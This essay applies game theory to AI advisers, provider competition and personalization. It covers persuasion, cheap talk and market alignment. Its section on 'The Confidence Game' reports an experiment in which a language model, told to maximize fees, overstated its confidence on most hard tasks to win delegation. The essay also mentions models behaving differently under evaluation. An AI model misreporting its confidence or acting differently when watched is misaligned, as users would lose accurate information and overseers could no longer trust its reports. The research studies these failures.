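In the anonymous game, adding a user can make all users worse off. Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi prove this with a small example (Theorem 5.2). There are two equally likely states and one provider, which knows the state. The user gets 1 for matching the state, 2/3 for a safe action and 0 for a wrong guess. The provider gets half of whatever she gets, so it tells her the state. Then a second user with the same preferences arrives, and the provider now gets half of its old utility, plus 1/2 if the newcomer takes the safe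 action. Disclosing the state would give the provider 1/4. If it stays silent, both users take the safe action and it gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. It therefore stays silent, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

If this provider could personalize, it would tell the first user the state and withhold it from the newcomer, and its payoff would be 3/4. The first user's payoff would return to 1, and the newcomer's would stay at 2/3.

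### How far the comparison with prices goes

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* draws on a parallel with pricing to make its case for personalization. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two competing firms that could charge each customer a different price. In the only equilibrium, both firms did so, although they might have earned more with uniform prices. The polling example has the same structure, because each provider informs its own voter and both finish with 1/3 instead of 2/3.

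The parallel is weaker on whether providers would choose to personalize. In the model of Thisse and Vives, firms charge different prices even when they could first commit to a uniform one. In the polling example, a provider does better to give up personalization if it can. Suppose only party 1's provider can personalize. It informs voter 1. Party 2's provider can no longer keep her at home, so it does best to publish the station for everybody. Each provider gets 1/3. If neither could personalize, both could stay silent and get 2/3. The two providers might therefore prefer to release anonymous models, but the theorem takes the ability to personalize as given.

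*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) shows that personalized pricing helps consumers when market coverage is high, for instance because there are many firms, and hurts them when coverage is low. Consumers can also be worse off when only some firms have the data to personalize prices than when all or none do.

### How separate rules can exploit users

With one adviser, or several that want the same thing, personalization can take away what a public rule would have left the user. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, worked out the best private messages for a sender who wants many receivers to adopt a product. Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, restate part of the result as a formula. When the product is good, the sender recommends it to everyone. When it is bad, the sender can still recommend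 it to receiver i with probability up to

aᵢ = min{ γ/(1 − γ) × gᵢ/lᵢ, 1 },

where γ is the probability that the product is good, gᵢ is what she gains by buying a good one and lᵢ is what she loses by buying a bad one.

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3. The first buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. The second also gains 1 from a good product but loses 3 from a bad one, so she is more cautious. With private messages, the seller's adviser can recommend three in seven bad products to the first buyer and one in seven to the second. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, each buyer is then indifferent about following the recommendation and gains nothing on average. With a single public rule, the adviser does best to satisfy the cautious buyer, so it recommends only one in seven bad products to both. The first buyer now gains on average, because this rule is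 more accurate than the one she would have accepted.

| Rule | First buyer | Second buyer | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Seller's best public rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Seller's best private rules | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A second adviser that also wants sales may not help the user, just as a second prosecutor didn't protect the judge. Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi argue that competition stops providers from exploiting private channels, because they must reveal everything to win the user. But in their model, a provider gains from winning a user only if she then does something it wants. The argument therefore depends on Weak Market Alignment, which fails here because both advisers want the user to buy whether or not the product is good.

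If buyers compared recommendations, the first buyer would learn that the product was bad whenever the adviser recommended it to her and not to the second buyer. But *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) shows that partial leaks may not help buyers. A sender can do as well as with fully private messages unless some receiver sees everything that another one sees. The proof uses a technique from cryptography to split each message across several channels, so that a receiver who sees only some of them learns nothing from them.

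Public messages can be exploitative too. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and three equally likely states. In each state, a proposal is worth 1.1 to one voter and −1 to each of the other two. A majority rejects it if voters have no information about the state, or full information. A politician who wants it to pass can publicly rule out one of the two states that didn't occur. The two voters who could still gain then expect 0.05 each and vote in favour. The proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average. This can't happen in the model of Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi, where a user's payoff doesn't depend on what other users do, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover collective decisions such as votes.

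### Evidence on personalized models

Experiments differ on how much personal data adds to an AI system's persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study with 900 participants, the model with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. This comparison mixes the effect of the data with the difference between the model and a human. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages from a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another.

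These experiments test whether an argument is more persuasive when it is tailored to the reader. The seller's private rules work by giving different people different information, so they could succeed even if tailored arguments are no more persuasive than generic ones.

Personal data can also make advice worse when no provider gains from it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models on questions where agreeing with the user was inappropriate. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question made every model agree more often, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A model that agrees with a doctor whether or not she is right garbles its information.

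*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalization but warns that a system might gradually shift what its users want towards commercially or politically valuable ends. Theorem 3.1 doesn't capture this harm, because it treats each user's utility as fixed. If an adviser had taught a doctor to prefer drug A for its own sake, she would reach her benchmark by prescribing it.

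Personalization also makes the model's rule harder to learn. If the model follows one public rule, a doctor can find out how it answered her colleagues and check how their patients did. If it follows a separate rule with her, she may learn little from their experience about the advice she gets.

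## When the user cannot know the AI's reporting rule

In the proof of Theorem 1, a provider can win the doctor over by switching to honest advice because she sees the new rule and responds to it. If she can't see it, she keeps interpreting the adviser's messages as before, and the switch may gain the provider nothing. Collina and colleagues justify the assumption that users know the rule by the fact that model weights are fixed, but a provider can change the rule without changing the weights. The assumption also fails if a model behaves differently under evaluation, because the rule a hospital observes during a trial then differs from the one its doctors get afterwards.

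### One adviser whose words cost nothing

In cheap talk, the adviser is free to choose what to say after it learns the state. Suppose a doctor has chosen a drug and must now choose the dose. The best dose is a share x of the largest safe dose, and x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The doctor prescribes a share d and loses (d − x)². The adviser's sponsor wants to sell slightly more of the drug, so the adviser loses (d − x − b)², where the bias b is 1/20.

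If the doctor believed exact figures, the adviser would add 1/20 to each. If she subtracted 1/20 to compensate, it would add 1/10, and it would offset any larger correction in the same way. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the adviser can still convey roughly where x lies. In every equilibrium it reports, in effect, which of several intervals contains x, and the doctor prescribes the middle of that interval.

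A coarse scale works because the adviser can't exaggerate by a little. It would have to name the next interval up, and for most patients that would overshoot the dose it wants. At a cut point between two intervals it must be indifferent, so the dose it wants there lies halfway between the two doses the doctor might prescribe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, turns this into an equation for successive cut points t:

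tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, which is 1/5 here. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Best dose lies between | Doctor prescribes | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2/15 | 1/15 | 2/15 |
| 2/15 and 7/15 | 3/10 | 5/15 |
| 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 | 8/15 |

A fourth interval would not fit, because even if the first had no width, the other three would need widths of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to more than 1. At most three messages therefore carry meaning. The adviser is most precise about low doses, where its advice goes against its own interest. Two intervals need a total width of more than 4b, so an adviser whose bias b is 1/4 or more conveys nothing.

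This leaves both parties worse off. The doctor's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero if she knew x. The adviser's average loss is always the doctor's plus b², so it too would prefer her to know x. If it could bind itself to a rule, it would choose full disclosure. In this example, the doctor lacks information only because the adviser cannot make its honesty believable.

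Besides the three-interval equilibrium, there is one with two intervals and one in which the adviser's words mean nothing and the doctor ignores them. By Crawford and Sobel's theorem, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects an error in their proof without changing the result.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel gave a reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. An adviser biased towards high doses should be able to convince the doctor when it says that the best dose is the lowest possible, so an equilibrium is suspect if the adviser would gain by doing so. Suppose the patient needs 0 and the adviser wants 1/20. The doctor prescribes 1/2 if she ignores all messages, and 1/5 if there are two intervals. In both cases the adviser would rather reveal that the best dose is 0 and have her prescribe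 that. With three intervals she prescribes 1/15, which is closer to 1/20 than 0 is, so the adviser would not gain by revealing it. Wolitzky adds that the formal support for this selection needs further assumptions, such as a small chance that the adviser is honest and the doctor credulous.

An adviser that only wants to make a sale can still say something useful if it has more than one thing to sell. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and earns the same from selling either. The buyer can believe "the first is better than the second" because the seller has no reason to favour one, but she would not believe "both are excellent". The comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A chatbot that earns the same commission on every product could compare them credibly for the same reason, but its comparisons would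 be less credible if one sponsor paid more.

Advice can still be informative when the adviser's commissions are unequal. In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, recast here with drugs, half the patients need drug 1 and half need drug 2. The adviser earns 1 point when the doctor prescribes drug 1 and 2 points when she prescribes drug 2, regardless of which drug the patient needs. The doctor prescribes a drug only if she is at least 75% sure the patient needs it. An adviser that could commit to a reporting rule would recommend drug 2 for every patient who needs it and for a third of those who need drug 1. The doctor would follow every recommendation, and the adviser would earn an average of 5/3 points per patient.

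Without commitment, the adviser would name drug 2 every time unless the doctor removed the incentive to do so. She can do this by following the advice on drug 2 only half the time, since at 75% she is indifferent anyway. Both recommendations are then worth 1 point to the adviser, so it can keep using the same rule. The doctor has the same information and expected utility as before, but the adviser is worse off. Wolitzky warns that equilibria of this kind may be fragile. They depend on the adviser varying its message with facts it doesn't care about, and any slight preference could determine the message instead.

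### Why a second adviser may no longer help

In the original drug example, the two advisers' biases cancelled exactly, and under commitment the doctor prescribed correctly in every equilibrium. Without commitment, she does no better in any equilibrium than if she had not consulted the advisers.

However the doctor responds to the two advisers' messages, each pair of messages leads her to prescribe A with some probability. The adviser sponsored by A's maker wants this probability as high as possible, whether the patient needs A or B, because its bonus of 2 outweighs the 1 point for a correct prescription. The other adviser always wants it as low as possible. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game over that probability, and the game is the same for both kinds of patient. A zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value, so patients who need A and patients who need B are equally likely to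 get A. Since the doctor's prescriptions don't depend on what the patient needs, the best she can do is prescribe B to everybody, which is right for 70 patients in 100.

Whatever the facts, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defender wants an acquittal, so the judge gets 5/3 in every equilibrium without commitment, compared with 2 in every equilibrium with commitment.

This argument fails if the bonuses are small. With 0.2 points per sale instead of 2, each adviser would rather see the right drug prescribed, and honest advice is an equilibrium even with one adviser. But every cheap-talk game, regardless of the number of advisers or what they want, also has an equilibrium in which the advice carries no information and the user ignores it. No theorem about cheap talk can therefore guarantee, as Theorem 1 does under commitment, that in *every* equilibrium she does better than she would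 without advice.

When the choice is a matter of degree, such as a dose, a second adviser can help more. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. She gains from consulting the second expert if the two are biased in opposite directions, but not if they are biased in the same direction.

With two advisers, the user can also compare reports. Suppose she trusts them when they agree and takes an extreme action that both would hate when they disagree. Neither then wants to deviate alone, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust, because the user has to believe that the extreme action is best for her when the reports differ. If an adviser occasionally makes an honest mistake, disagreement no longer justifies that belief. Battaglini (2002) allowed for such mistakes and found that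 two advisers with large enough biases can't fully inform her about a single quantity.

His more hopeful result concerns decisions with several dimensions. Suppose a doctor must choose both a dose and a length of treatment. One adviser wants the dose too high but has no bias about the length, and the other wants the treatment too long but has no bias about the dose. She can ask the first only about the length and the second only about the dose. Each then influences only the part of the decision where it agrees with her, so both answer truthfully. The method works in two or more dimensions for almost any pair of biases, provided they don't lie along the same line.

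Exactly opposite biases do lie along the same line. If one adviser wants every dose 1/20 too high and the other 1/20 too low, the average of their utilities is

−½[(d − x − b)² + (d − x + b)²] = −(d − x)² − b²,

which is the doctor's own utility minus a constant. Market alignment therefore holds exactly, so this is the case in which commitment protects her best. But asking each adviser only about what it has no stake in can't tell her the dose, because both have a stake in it.

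Battaglini's method also needs every combination of answers to be possible, and Ambrus and Takahashi showed that it can fail otherwise. For example, if the dose and the length together can't exceed a safe limit, the adviser that wants a higher dose gains by understating the length, because a shorter treatment leaves room for more of the drug. When the possible combinations form a bounded region with a smooth edge, no equilibrium that survives occasional mistakes fully informs the doctor.

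### Evidence that nobody can fake

A doctor who can check what she is told is in a different position. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces the study of such cases to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which an informed party can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose a drug's maker has run a trial that scores the drug from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. The maker's adviser can show the doctor the result or say nothing, and it wants her opinion of the drug to be as high as possible. If she took silence to mean an average drug, with a score of 50, the adviser would show every result above 50. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so the adviser would also show every result above 25. Silence would now mean 12.5 on average, and the argument repeats until the adviser gains by showing every score except 0, so the doctor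 learns every score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

She has to be sure that the trial took place, however. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed disclosure by a party that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that 75 of 100 drugs have a trial result, and the doctor can't tell which. An adviser with no result must stay silent, and one with a bad result can now hide among them. Let t be the score below which advisers hide their results. The doctor's estimate on hearing nothing is the average of the untested drugs, which score 50, and the hidden ones, which score t/2. An adviser with a result of exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and keeping quiet, so this estimate has to equal t. If q is the share of drugs with a result, the solution is

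t = 100s / (1 + s), where s = √(1 − q).

With q at 0.75, s is 1/2 and t is 33.3. Of the 75 tested drugs, 25 score below 33.3, and their advisers say nothing. Those 25 average 16.7 and the 25 untested drugs average 50, so the doctor's estimate is 33.3, as required. Because she cannot tell the two groups apart, on average she overestimates the hidden drugs and underestimates the untested ones.

Even a small doubt about whether advisers have a result lets them hide the worst ones. If 99 drugs in 100 have a result, advisers still hide scores below 9. An AI adviser is well placed to exploit such doubts, because a doctor reading its answer can't easily tell whether it searched for side effects and found none, or found some and left them out. A log of its searches would help her more than another assurance that its answer is accurate.

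Whether evidence protects the user also depends on commitment. Frechette (2017) modeled a sender whose commitment ranges from none to complete. When messages can't be verified, the user learns nothing without commitment and more as commitment increases. When they can be verified, she learns everything without commitment and less as commitment increases. With complete commitment, verifiability makes no difference. The drug adviser's case follows the same pattern if verifiable evidence means proof of which drug a patient needs.

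| Adviser's rule | Its statements | Doctor | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Unverifiable | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Fixed in advance | Verifiable | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Free to change | Unverifiable | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Free to change | Verifiable | 1 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the adviser can't commit to staying silent, so it shows proof for every patient who needs A, and the doctor knows that all the others need B. In the second row, the adviser has committed to showing proof only for 40 of the patients who need B. It stays silent about the other 30 and about everyone who needs A, and the doctor prescribes A whenever the adviser is silent. So with a single biased adviser, the doctor benefits from evidence only when the adviser can't commit to withholding it.

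### Between a fixed rule and no rule

A deployed model probably falls between these extremes. Its weights may produce most of its answers while the provider adjusts the rest. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin study a sender that sets a rule in advance but with some probability can replace the rule's message with any other. The receiver knows this probability but not which messages the sender replaced.

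Let χ be the probability that the drug adviser's fixed rule determines the message. Otherwise the adviser names A, because it always prefers that drug. The doctor follows a recommendation of A as long as the adviser names A for no more than 30 of the 70 patients who need B. When χ is 0.8, the rule does not apply to a fifth of these 70 patients, and the adviser names A for all 14 of them. Under the rule, it can then name A for at most 16 of the other 56, a rate of 20 in 70, compared with 30 in 70 under full commitment. In total the adviser still names A for 60 patients in 100 and earns 1.9.

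The fixed rule can make up for the tampering in this way until χ falls to 4/7, or about 57%, at which point the rule has to be completely honest. Below 4/7, the replaced messages alone name A for more than 30 patients who need B, so the doctor stops following the advice and the adviser's average drops from 1.9 to 0.7. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin found such sudden drops in their general model too. They also found that a receiver can be better off with a less credible sender, because that sender may have to set a more informative rule to be believed at all. In this example the doctor gains nothing, because the tampering cancels what the more honest rule adds.

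Lin and Liu instead assume that the user can see how often the sender uses each message but not whether the sender uses it in the right cases. A rule is credible if the sender can't gain by shuffling its messages among the cases while keeping their frequencies the same, a change the user couldn't detect.

The rule that earned the drug adviser 1.9 passes this test. It recommends A for 60 patients, including all 30 who need it. If the adviser moved an A recommendation from one of those 30 to a patient who needs B, it would lose 3 points on the first patient and gain only 1 on the second. A doctor could therefore rely on the rule just by counting the adviser's recommendations, without finding out which patients needed which drug. This makes commitment more plausible than it seemed when she had to check each recommendation against the truth.

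The test fails if the sponsor profits most when patients who need B are prescribed A. Suppose each such prescription were worth 5 points to the adviser instead of 2, perhaps because the patient stays ill and keeps buying. The adviser would then gain 4 points and lose 3 by moving the label. It could name A for 60 patients who all need B, and the doctor's count would be the same.

Chance can also provide some of the benefit of commitment. In 2004, Krishna and Morgan let the parties in the dose example talk more than once, with a lottery in between. Wolitzky works out their case for a bias of 1/10. With a single message, the adviser can at best tell the doctor whether the dose is above or below 3/10. In the longer conversation, the adviser first says whether it is above or below 1/5. If it is above, a lottery gives the adviser a 5/9 chance to go on to say whether it is above or below 2/5.

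An adviser whose patient needs slightly less than 1/5 would like to claim more, but it reports honestly at the first step because claiming more risks losing the lottery, in which case the doctor would prescribe 3/5. The doctor's average loss falls by less than 3%, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman and colleagues found that for biases below 1/8, even a trusted intermediary who may alter the adviser's messages can't improve on such a conversation.

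### Reputation and the Confidence Game

Dealing with the same user again could also keep an adviser honest. Sobel showed in 1985 that a sender may tell the truth for a while to build credibility. But concern for reputation can backfire. In Ely and Välimäki's 2003 model, a car mechanic's efforts to look good lead customers to stop hiring him.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply this reasoning to an AI agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to give it a task. In their example, a software engineer has a series of features to build. She always succeeds when she builds one herself, but she can also delegate it to the agent for a fee, which she pays whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports it as high or low, and its goal is to collect fees.

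In the experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She loses 0.5 in effort if she does it herself and pays a fee of 0.1 if she delegates it. The agent succeeds at an easy task 85% of the time and at a hard one 15% of the time, so delegating is worth 0.75 to her on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the work herself. She therefore delegates if she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

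The user does not know whether the agent is honest, meaning it always reports the truth, or strategic. She also does not know whether it is able, meaning 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, meaning only 20% are. She learns how a task turned out only if she delegates it, so an agent that talks her out of delegating also prevents her from seeing it fail.

The game lasts two periods. In the second, the agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after a high report, every strategic agent gives one, but she may still delegate. Suppose she considers the agent 50% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able. In 100 such cases, 50 tasks are easy and produce high reports, and strategic agents also give high reports on 25 hard tasks. The success rate after a high report is then about 62%, just enough for her to delegate.

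An agent that bluffs in the first period risks losing the second fee. Even so, Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either period, even when the agents are patient. If every agent reported honestly, a high report would always mean an easy task. The user would attribute any failure after a high report to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, and her opinion of the agent wouldn't change. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed.

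How often the AI bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user is 90% sure of both its honesty and its ability, she will trust it even after a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task. If she is 50% sure of each, she stops trusting it after one failure. If every strategic agent bluffed, a high report followed by a failure would lower her belief in its honesty from 50% to 13%. She would then expect only about a 45% chance of success after another high report, so she wouldn't delegate again.

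The agent with this fragile reputation compares the fee it gains now with the later fee it will probably lose. If δ is the weight it puts on the current period and 1 − δ the weight on the next, bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

that is, when δ is above 0.46. A more patient agent can't bluff every time, because failure would cost it too much. It can't stop altogether either, because failure would then cost it nothing. It bluffs on some hard tasks, and the user sometimes forgives a failure. With still worse reputations, where even a success wouldn't restore trust after a high report, bluffing every time pays only if the agent values the current fee more than the next one.

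This equilibrium has two unexpected features. Below the threshold of 0.46, greater patience makes the user more forgiving but doesn't reduce the bluffing. The agent also bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because she then blames more of its failures on bad luck.

An agent may also understate its confidence, but only in an odd kind of equilibrium where the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Strategic agents then report low confidence on all their easy tasks and overstate their confidence on some hard ones. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest agents. The user must therefore consider the agent less than 50% likely to be honest.

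### The game with a language model

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it the rules, that it was strategic and able, and that its report need not match the truth. They also told it its true chance of success, 85% or 15%, so a false report could not come from misjudging that chance. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and the weight on the current fee, and obtained 3,999 valid reports. They calculated the user's choices from the theory rather than having a person or second model play the user.

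The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so nearly all its misreports were overstatements. In cases where an agent should always bluff in theory, it bluffed 72% of the time. Its estimates suggest that it didn't bluff more because it misjudged the user. It estimated about a 68% chance that she would accept a high report when she was certain to, and it overestimated how fragile its reputation was. Given those estimates, it nearly always chose the report with the higher expected payoff. A model that understood the user's reasoning better would presumably bluff more.

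The model also answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, this time without being told the odds. Outside the game, it was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When it reported 90% or more, it was correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

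Arghal and colleagues measured the harm from bluffing in the first experiment against the gain from delegation, which is how much better off a user is with an honest agent than with no agent. A naive user, who believes the model's reports, loses 68% of that gain. Bluffs hurt her this much because delegating a hard task leaves her 0.45 worse off than doing it herself, while delegating an easy one leaves her only 0.25 better off.

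A sophisticated user, who knows how often the model bluffs, recovers only some of the loss, because about 71% of it is information that the reports no longer contain. She can discount a high report, but she can't tell which ones are bluffs, so she either accepts some hard tasks or gives up some easy ones. Any user loses about 48% of the whole gain from delegation, and a naive user loses about another 20%. The defender's rule harmed the judge in the same way.

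These averages include some honest agents, in line with the user's beliefs. If every agent were strategic, a naive user would do better with an agent than without one only if at least 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, she would still lose 36% of the gain.

The researchers told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its fees, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would bluff without such a goal. The naive user's loss also ranged from 68% to 85% depending on the wording of the prompt, and the wording used for the main results produced the smallest loss. The experiment does show that a model can estimate its own odds accurately and still misreport them when it gains by misreporting. Better calibration alone would therefore not solve the problem.

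In The Confidence Game, the user can either delegate a task to the one agent or do it herself, so neither the theory nor the experiment shows whether a competitor that could expose a bluff, or take over the next task, would make the agent more honest. The user also considers only the current task, whereas one who looked ahead might delegate some tasks just to learn about the agent.

### Handing over the decision

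A user who can't rely on what an adviser says may do better to let it act, within limits. In the dose example, where the bias is 1/20, Wolitzky says that if the doctor can commit to not interfering, she does best by letting the adviser choose any dose up to 19/20 of the maximum. Most patients then get 1/20 too much, and her average loss is 0.0023, about a seventh of her loss under the best cheap talk. The adviser uses everything it knows because the doctor won't change its choice.

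To set the right limit, the doctor must know how large the bias is, and she must accept doses that she knows are slightly too high. But she may not know the AI's aims at all. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang studied this problem in 2025. In their model, a designer decides which facts about patients to reveal to an AI that may be misaligned, before it predicts who needs treatment. Revealing more facts makes the AI more useful if it is aligned, but also increases the harm it can do if it isn't.

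Suppose the designer would gain 2 points from revealing a fact if the AI is aligned and lose 6 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the AI is aligned, revealing the fact helps on average only when 2p is more than 6(1 − p), so p must be above 75%. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the designer should reveal the facts that identify small groups of patients with a high need for treatment, and leave the AI unable to tell the remaining patients apart.

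## Whether AI models differ enough for the result to apply

Under Theorem 1, even a doctor who knows every adviser's rule and reasons correctly can lose up to 2ε, so the guarantee is useful to her only if the alignment error ε is small. Collina and colleagues give two main reasons to expect a small ε. Commercial biases may cancel, as they do for the rival drug makers, or developers may all aim at the user's goals and err in different directions. Their experiments show that a weighted mixture of AI systems often matches a person's judgements better than any one system. But the experiments did not measure what any real provider wants, and other researchers have found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

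### Biases that cancel

In the drug example, both drugs have a sponsor, but nobody sponsors prescribing nothing. If some patients do best without a drug, this option has the same effect as the unsponsored third drug did, and ε is again 1/2. The makers compete over which drug the doctor prescribes, but both would rather she prescribed a drug than nothing.

An adviser with the opposite interest would fix this. Suppose a health insurer sponsors a third adviser, which gets 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes nothing, plus 1 point whenever the doctor makes the right decision. Every choice now earns the three advisers an average bonus of 2/3, so ε is zero. Whether someone profits from each of the user's options therefore matters more than how many companies are in the market.

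### Errors that average out

Biases can also cancel without any commercial conflict. Proposition 3 of Collina and colleagues treats each adviser's utility as a random draw. For every action and state, the draw equals the user's utility on average, it lies between 0 and 1, and different advisers' draws are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k such draws misses its target by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2kε²). With |A| actions and |Y| states, the chance of a miss anywhere is at most |A| × |Y| times as large. It stays below δ if

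k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²).

With 5 actions, 10 states, ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 7.6, so k, the number of models needed, is 7.6/0.005, or about 1,520. If that many models err independently, the user loses at most 0.1 at that confidence level.

Ten times as many actions would require only about 460 more models, but halving ε quadruples the number required to about 6,080. For a market of six models, the formula gives an ε of about 0.8, which is too large to guarantee anything. Any guarantee requires at least 16 models.

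The formula is too pessimistic in allowing each model's utility to differ from the user's by as much as the scale permits. If every model's utility were within 0.1 of the user's, 61 models would be enough. The formula also gives all models equal weight, while market alignment allows any non-negative weights.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of k models has a mean squared error of

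ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of a single model. With ρ at 0.5, six models reduce the squared error to 58% of its original size, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%.

### What a shared bias does to ε

Suppose adviser i's utility is u + s + dᵢ, where u is the user's utility, s is a bias that all advisers share and dᵢ is the adviser's own bias. If the dᵢ cancel under some set of weights, the weighted average is u + s. The constant c in the definition of market alignment can shift s up or down but can't flatten it, so the alignment error is

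ε = (max s − min s) / 2.

If every adviser overrates every outcome by 0.2, the constant accounts for the bias. A shared bias that depends only on the state, such as how many patients need drug A, is also harmless, although it counts towards ε. No adviser can change the state, so this bias has the same average in equilibrium as after an adviser switches strategy, and it cancels in the proof. A shared preference for some actions over others does not cancel, however many advisers there are.

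For example, suppose 50 of 100 patients clearly need a drug, and the doctor gets 1 point for prescribing it to them and 0 otherwise. The other 50 are slightly better off without it, so she gets 1 point for not prescribing and 0.9 for prescribing. Every adviser gets the same points as the doctor, plus 0.2 whenever she prescribes. Then ε is 0.1, and Theorem 1 allows a loss of up to 0.2.

If all the advisers say nothing, the doctor prescribes to everybody and gets 0.95, while each adviser gets 1.15. An adviser that revealed who needs the drug would get only 1.1. Silence is therefore an equilibrium for any number of these advisers, and it leaves the doctor 0.05 worse off than if she knew who needed the drug. If the drug clearly harmed the second group, each adviser would prefer that she not prescribe it to them and would tell her who they were. A small shared bias therefore does harm in close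 decisions, while a large one can make competition useless, as with the two silent prosecutors.

### Tests with reworded prompts

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of misaligned utilities can come close to a user's own. For moral judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They told GPT-4.1 mini to answer as an everyday person with common sense and to score each action from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right). These scores represented the user's utility. The larger GPT-4.1 then reworded the instruction in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each wording. The 100 variants represented advisers whose developers had tried to match the user's values but fallen short.

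For films, the user's utility was the average human rating of each MovieLens film with at least 20 ratings. The advisers were 100 versions of a prompt asking a language model to rate films as an average viewer.

The researchers looked for the non-negative weights that brought the combined scores closest to the user's, and measured the fit on held-out items. With all 100 variants, the best combination had a mean squared error about 52% below that of the best single variant on ETHICS and about 75% below on MovieLens. The root mean squared error is a better comparison because ε is not a squared quantity, and it was about 31% lower on ETHICS and 50% lower on MovieLens. Only about 18 variants on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens had positive weights.

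Plain averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single variant. This counts against the argument from independent errors, because Proposition 3 relies on the plain average. If the variants had erred independently around the human ratings, averaging 100 of them would have cut the squared error to about a hundredth of a typical variant's. Their errors evidently tended in the same direction, and fitted weights were needed to correct part of this shared error.

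ETHICS is a poor test for shared bias because GPT-4.1 mini produced both the user's scores and the advisers', so any moral blind spot it has is in both. The researchers repeated the test with more varied advisers, based on six moral outlooks (including those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst) or on fans of six film genres, and found similar results. But these advisers were still prompts the researchers had written, not products of rival companies.

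### Tests with survey answers

OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset, contains opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of individual Americans and of nine language models. Collina and colleagues gave each respondent a positive utility for the answer she had chosen and zero for the others. A model's utility for an answer was the probability it gave to that answer. Averaged over 50 respondents per survey, the best non-negative combination of the models' utilities always came closer to the respondent's utility than the best single model did, and its error generally fell as the number of models grew.

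*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* uses the same dataset but treats demographic groups as the users. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. For Weak Market Alignment, combinations of models again fitted better than the best single model or the plain average. Among political groups, the fit was worst for very conservative respondents, and among income groups in a 2021 survey, it was worst for people earning $100,000 or more. The worst-fitted groups had errors 5% to 20% above the average error.

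This test can't show whether real providers value each user's action separately, as the weak condition requires. The researchers defined each model's utility as an average over the groups, which makes that part of the condition true by definition.

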